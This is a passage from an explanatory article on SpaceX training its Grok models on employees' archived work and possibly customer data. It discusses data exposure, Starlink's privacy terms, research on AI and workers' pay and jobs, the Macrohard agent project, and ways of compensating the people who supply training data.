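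Strangers could find the apps without being sent a link. Each app's address contained several random words, which were supposed to make it too hard to guess, but the words came at the start of the address, before "grok.me". A browser has to look up that part of the address before it can open the page, and some companies collect these lookups in searchable databases. Grok had a similar problem earlier, when search engines listed conversations that users had shared by link, as Digital Journal reported.

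Claroc and the company disagree about who was at fault. In Claroc's paid account, the option to let anyone with the link open an app was already selected at the publishing stage. The company replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts are set to "only you" by default. If so, employees must have changed the setting 24 times or made the apps before that default existed. The people who build Grok apparently didn't realize how public their work was, so it is hard to blame ordinary users for the same mistake.

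Claroc said the company ignored the first warning and took down its own 24 apps only after Claroc mentioned Musk in a post on X. Claroc also said the company had not taken down other users' apps.

Carelessness, rather than a model reproducing its training data, caused the Grok Build uploads, the leaked keys, the November leak and Meta's exposure of its employees' recordings to the whole company. The most immediate danger for SpaceX's employees may therefore be the collection of their files. To train Grok, the AI unit would have to gather files from many protected systems into one place, where a single wrong setting could expose them all, even if the finished model never reproduced any of them.

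### Starlink customers and launch customers

"All SpaceX information" could also include information about customers. 박's claim that Musk planned to use Starlink data probably came from a misreading of his speech. But Starlink had already changed its privacy policy in January 2026, weeks before SpaceX bought xAI, so that it could train AI models on customers' personal data unless they opted out. The new policy also let it share data with outside "collaborators" for that purpose. Reuters found no such terms in the November 2025 version.

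Starlink collects data about its customers, including their contact and payment details, location and internet addresses. The policy didn't specify which of these Starlink would use for AI. Grok probably couldn't learn from what customers write to each other, because most websites and messaging apps encrypt their traffic. Starlink can usually see which service a customer connects to, but not the messages. Conversations with customer support are a more realistic source, since Starlink can read those.

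SpaceXAI's training summary for Grok 4.6 doesn't mention Starlink. The company ticked "yes" on the form when asked whether it had trained on data from its other services, but its explanation covers only people's interactions with Grok. So there is no evidence that Starlink customers' data has gone into Grok, though the company hasn't clearly denied it.

The most useful Starlink data for Musk's purposes may be the reports that millions of dishes send on how well they are working in snow, heat and heavy rain. Engineers could learn a lot about antennas from these reports without knowing who owns each dish, so SpaceX could remove the account numbers and precise locations and keep nearly all of the engineering value.

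The archive also contains secrets of the companies that pay SpaceX to launch their satellites. Before a launch, a customer has to tell SpaceX how heavy its satellite is, how it attaches to the rocket and how it responds to vibration. Amazon has launched satellites on SpaceX's Falcon 9, although it competes with both Starlink and Grok. It would presumably object if Grok learned from its satellite data, and launch contracts normally restrict how each side can use the other's information.

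## Who gains when a model learns employees' work

At the end of the all-hands meeting, Musk said that if SpaceX came to dominate AI on Earth and in space, the result would be much larger profits and a golden age of civilization, according to IT之家. He said employees might take holidays on the Moon and, according to The Next Web, gave his word that anyone at SpaceX who wanted to go to the Moon or Mars would be able to.

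Workers at other companies have mostly feared that they were training their own replacements. That fear and Musk's promise could both come true, because a company can grow much richer while needing fewer of the people who taught its model. The promise also covers people "at SpaceX", which presumably excludes anyone the company dismisses before the flights begin.

### What copying does to the price of a skill

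An engineer who is good at diagnosing faulty valves can work on only one or two at a time, and another engineer may need years to become as good. A company that wants more diagnoses must therefore pay for more engineers, and the scarcity of good ones keeps their pay up. Training a model is expensive, but the company then pays only for computing time to run each additional copy.

Suppose a company employs ten such engineers. Each costs $200,000 a year and handles 100 faults, so a diagnosis costs $2,000. The company then trains a model on their reports. The model drafts a diagnosis for $20, and an engineer checks it in a fifth of the time it used to take to diagnose the fault. Two engineers can handle all 1,000 faults, and each diagnosis costs $420.

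Whether the other eight keep their jobs depends on how many more faults the company wants to investigate at the lower price. If it investigates 5,000 a year, it still needs all ten. Even then, their pay could fall if a recent graduate can check the model's drafts as well as a veteran can, because the company could replace any of the ten with someone cheaper. Each engineer would be doing five times as much work with less power to ask for a raise.

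Training Grok on employees' work could instead make veterans more valuable, if they are the only ones who can spot the one draft in fifty that would destroy a rocket. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson studied about four decades of data on American occupations. They found that pay tended to rise and employment to fall when automation removed the simpler tasks from a job. When it removed the expert tasks, more people could do what was left, so pay tended to fall and employment to rise. Musk wants Grok to be "by far the best engineer", which would put it in competition with engineers for the expert tasks.

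An engineer who knows something that nobody else does can threaten to leave with it, but the threat is much weaker once a model has learned it. Because SpaceX plans to sell Grok to everyone, an engineer who moved to a pump company might find that the company already pays to use Grok for a fair imitation of the same skill. The pump company's own engineers would also face competition from Grok, though they contributed nothing to it and own no SpaceX shares.

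### The customer-support study

The best evidence on what happens when a model learns from a company's strongest workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company. Most worked in the Philippines.

The company gave some agents an AI assistant that read each chat live and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on the company's past conversations, along with each one's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant could therefore learn what the best agents did differently. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

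With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The average hides a large difference between workers:

- Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30 per cent more and gave better answers. Agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six.
- The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

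The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. They kept some of the improvement during outages of the assistant, which suggests that they had learned from it and weren't just copying its suggestions.

The top agents supplied the most valuable training material but got almost no benefit from the tool. The researchers asked whether companies should pay workers for such data. They had no data on wages, so they couldn't tell whether the top agents lost money. Top agents could lose money where a company pays bonuses for beating the average, because a tool that improves everyone else's results would reduce their bonuses.

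At SpaceX, the equivalent of a top agent is a senior engineer whose archived reports cover twenty years of solved problems. The study suggests that new recruits would gain most from a Grok trained on those reports. Many people would call that a good result, and senior engineers have always trained juniors. But they normally get some credit and can train only a few at once.

The study's one big limit as a guide to 2026 is that its assistant only suggested replies, and a person had to send each one. Companies now sell AI agents that answer customers themselves.

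### What has happened to jobs

Call centres were among the first workplaces to use such agents widely, and employment there has begun to fall. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

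The fall coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. The Philippine industry's own association reported that the industry grew by about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That figure covers other outsourced office work as well as call centres. Both reports can be accurate if companies need less of this work overall but are moving what remains to cheaper countries. A drop of about 5 per cent in nearly three years is also slow for an occupation that people have long expected AI to wipe out.

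Young workers may be faring worse than the totals suggest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, examined payroll records covering millions of Americans. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In the customer-support study, however, novices benefited most. A plausible explanation is that AI makes each novice more productive but also lets companies hire fewer of them.

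Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggested that AI had mostly learned what people can get from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, whereas older workers also rely on what they learned on the job. If that is right, SpaceX's senior engineers have reason to worry, because Musk wants to train Grok on emails about failed tests and notes on repairs, which are the closest thing to a written record of what they learned on the job.

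### How much paid work agents can complete

Agents have improved very quickly at whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that paid freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The freelancers had needed nearly 29 hours per project on average. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the freelancer's.

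When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This doesn't mean AI can do 41 per cent of jobs, because the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client along the way, which is a large part of most office work, and somebody still has to recognize the 59 per cent of results that aren't good enough. But a client who can quickly tell a good result from a bad one might now try an agent first and hire a freelancer only if it fails.

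Claude reached that score without SpaceX's archive. So even keeping every SpaceX employee's records out of Grok would protect little beyond work that depends on the company's own parts and methods.

### Macrohard

The stated purpose of Macrohard, a project in the AI unit, is to do the work of whole companies. BusinessGhana reported that it was one of four main teams in the reorganization Musk presented at an xAI meeting in February 2026. Its work ranged from simple computer use to modelling entire corporations. Toby Pohlen, its new leader, told colleagues, "There should be rocket engines fully designed by AI."

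The project then nearly collapsed. Pohlen left after 16 days. Business Insider reported in March that more than 20 of the project's engineers had left or changed teams, and that xAI had suspended a data project employing 600 contractors. In *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described Macrohard as an attempt to build an agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can, and reported that xAI had put it on "pause".

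Musk revived it almost immediately in a different form. Reuters (2026) reported that on 11 March he announced that Tesla, his car company, would develop it jointly with xAI, also under the name Digital Optimus. Grok would be the "navigator" and decide what to do, while a Tesla model would process what was on the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. LexisNexis quoted Musk as writing, "In principle, it is capable of emulating the function of entire companies."

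On 2 December the AI unit broadcast its latest public product, an agent called Groktimus, playing *Diablo IV*, a fast action game, alongside three human players. henry (2026), in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*, explains that this is harder than filling in a form because most agents take a screenshot, think and then act, which is too slow to keep a game character alive. Groktimus has a small, fast network that turns the last five seconds of screen video directly into mouse movements and key presses, while a larger Grok model plans.

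Some viewers doubted the demonstration. The broadcast displayed the keys and clicks reaching the game, but as henry notes, that can't prove that a model produced them. Some Korean viewers thought a person had briefly taken over, and 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, also reported calls for technical verification. Even if the demonstration was genuine, a game is easier to learn than running a company, because an agent can replay a lost fight a thousand times, while nobody can rerun a company's year to find out whether a different supplier would have been better. Macrohard is therefore still active, but a long way from simulating a company in public.

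Macrohard's design suggests how employees' data could be used. The fast network would need recordings of screens and hands. The planning model would need information about why people did what they did, and old emails and reports could supply some of that. Musk hasn't said that SpaceX's records will go into Macrohard, so this is an inference. In its filing for the June share sale, SpaceX estimated its potential AI market at $26.5 trillion, most of it in applications for businesses, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The world spends about $6 trillion a year on information technology. The larger figure seems plausible only if companies pay for AI with money they now spend on wages.

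In September the AI unit advertised a smaller version of the idea. At a three-day event, staff would build a company live, with three human founders and Grok Bot as its "only employee" (The News International, *Elon Musk's SpaceX AI team to build a company live*, 2026).

### Three ways of paying people

SpaceX already owns most of its employees' work, so it will owe them nothing extra for training Grok on that work. Whether it should pay them anyway is a separate question, and people who contribute to AI already work under several arrangements.

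| | SpaceX employees | Hired AI tutors | Screen actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they agreed to do | Build rockets, satellites and software | Teach Grok | Perform, and allow described uses of a digital copy |
| How the company pays them | Salary and shares | By the hour | For the work and for use of the copy |
| If the AI product succeeds | Their shares may rise | Nothing extra | New uses need new consent and payment |
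| After they leave | They keep the shares they have earned | Nothing | The company still needs consent for new uses |

The best argument for Musk's side is that SpaceX has long given employees shares as part of their pay, so they gain too if Grok makes the company more valuable. Employees who are dismissed lose their salary but usually keep the shares they have fully earned. Many of the long-serving engineers whose records are in the archive are probably rich already.

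Shares are a poor way to pay for training data, though, because the number people hold doesn't match what they contribute. Suppose training on employees' work raised SpaceX's value by 1 per cent, which would be an enormous success for one set of training data. An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and holds $400,000 of shares would gain $4,000, about a week's pay. An engineer who joined last month and holds few shares would lose far more from being replaced than the shares could return. Someone who left in 2012 and sold all their shares would get nothing, however useful their old test reports were.

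The June listing gave some staff another way to buy shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set aside up to 5 per cent of the offered shares for "certain employees" and people chosen by executives. Based on the sale size Hong reported, that is about 28 million shares, worth roughly $3.75 billion at the offering price. Buyers had to pay that price, so the allocation was an opportunity to invest rather than a payment. The shares also give employees little say, because Musk's special shares carry ten votes each, and the filing warned that he would be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes.

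**Hourly pay** is a more transparent arrangement, because a tutor knows that the job is to teach a model, agrees to do it and can compare the rate with other work. In 2025 xAI advertised general tutoring jobs at $35 to $65 an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company later recruited accountants, scientists and comedians.

SpaceX could easily afford to treat its engineers the same way. If it paid 10,000 of them $50 on top of their salaries to spend an hour each week explaining past decisions to Grok, it would pay $26 million a year, a tiny fraction of its spending on data centres. It would probably get better data too, because the engineers could supply reasons that are missing from the files.

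Hourly pay for tutors stops when they finish teaching, though the model can use what it learned for years. xAI's mass dismissal of tutors showed how little security this arrangement offers. A fair rate for training a model to do one's own job would have to include some compensation for lost future income, which an hourly rate for week-to-week work usually doesn't.

**Actors' contracts** deal with that problem most directly. After a 118-day strike, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won terms on digital copies in its 2023 contract with the film and television studios. A studio that wanted to scan an actor had to give notice, provide a reasonably specific description of the intended use and get consent. It had to pay for the time spent on the scan and, if it used the copy in place of the actor in that production, generally for the days the actor would have worked. Using the copy in another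 production required fresh consent and a new negotiation. Video-game performers won similar protections in 2025, including a right to suspend consent during a strike so that companies can't replace them with their digital copies.

These terms would have suited xAI's Skippy recordings well. A tutor's face is as recognizable as an actor's, and a licence limited to one described use would have answered most of the tutors' complaints. The terms fit engineers less well. A digital actor is a copy of one person, and a producer can count the days it works. Grok would combine thousands of engineers' reports, so if it suggested rounding off a corner on a bracket, nobody could say whose idea that was. The actors' 2023 contract also left open how studios should pay for training models on performances in general, which is the question closest to SpaceX's.

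With a shared fund, SpaceX would not have to trace each idea to its source. It could pay a fixed share of Grok's revenue to everyone whose work was in the training data, including former employees, perhaps according to years of service. The payments would depend on Grok's sales. If 20,000 contributors shared 1 per cent of $1 billion in annual sales equally, each would get $500 a year. Hong reported that Musk told employees AI computing could one day bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year. One per cent of the lower figure would be $150,000 each, enough to replace a good salary. But much of that revenue would presumably come from renting out data centres, and SpaceX would object, with some reason, that engineers' old emails did not help to earn it.

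SpaceX has little need to offer any of this. Actors got their terms by stopping work while studios still needed them in person. SpaceX's employees have no union, the labour law that now applies to the company makes it harder to form one, and the archive is already on the company's computers. But employees still control the knowledge that isn't in the archive. SpaceX needs someone to tell it when Grok's answer about a valve is wrong and explain why, and for now the engineers who designed the valve are best able to do that.
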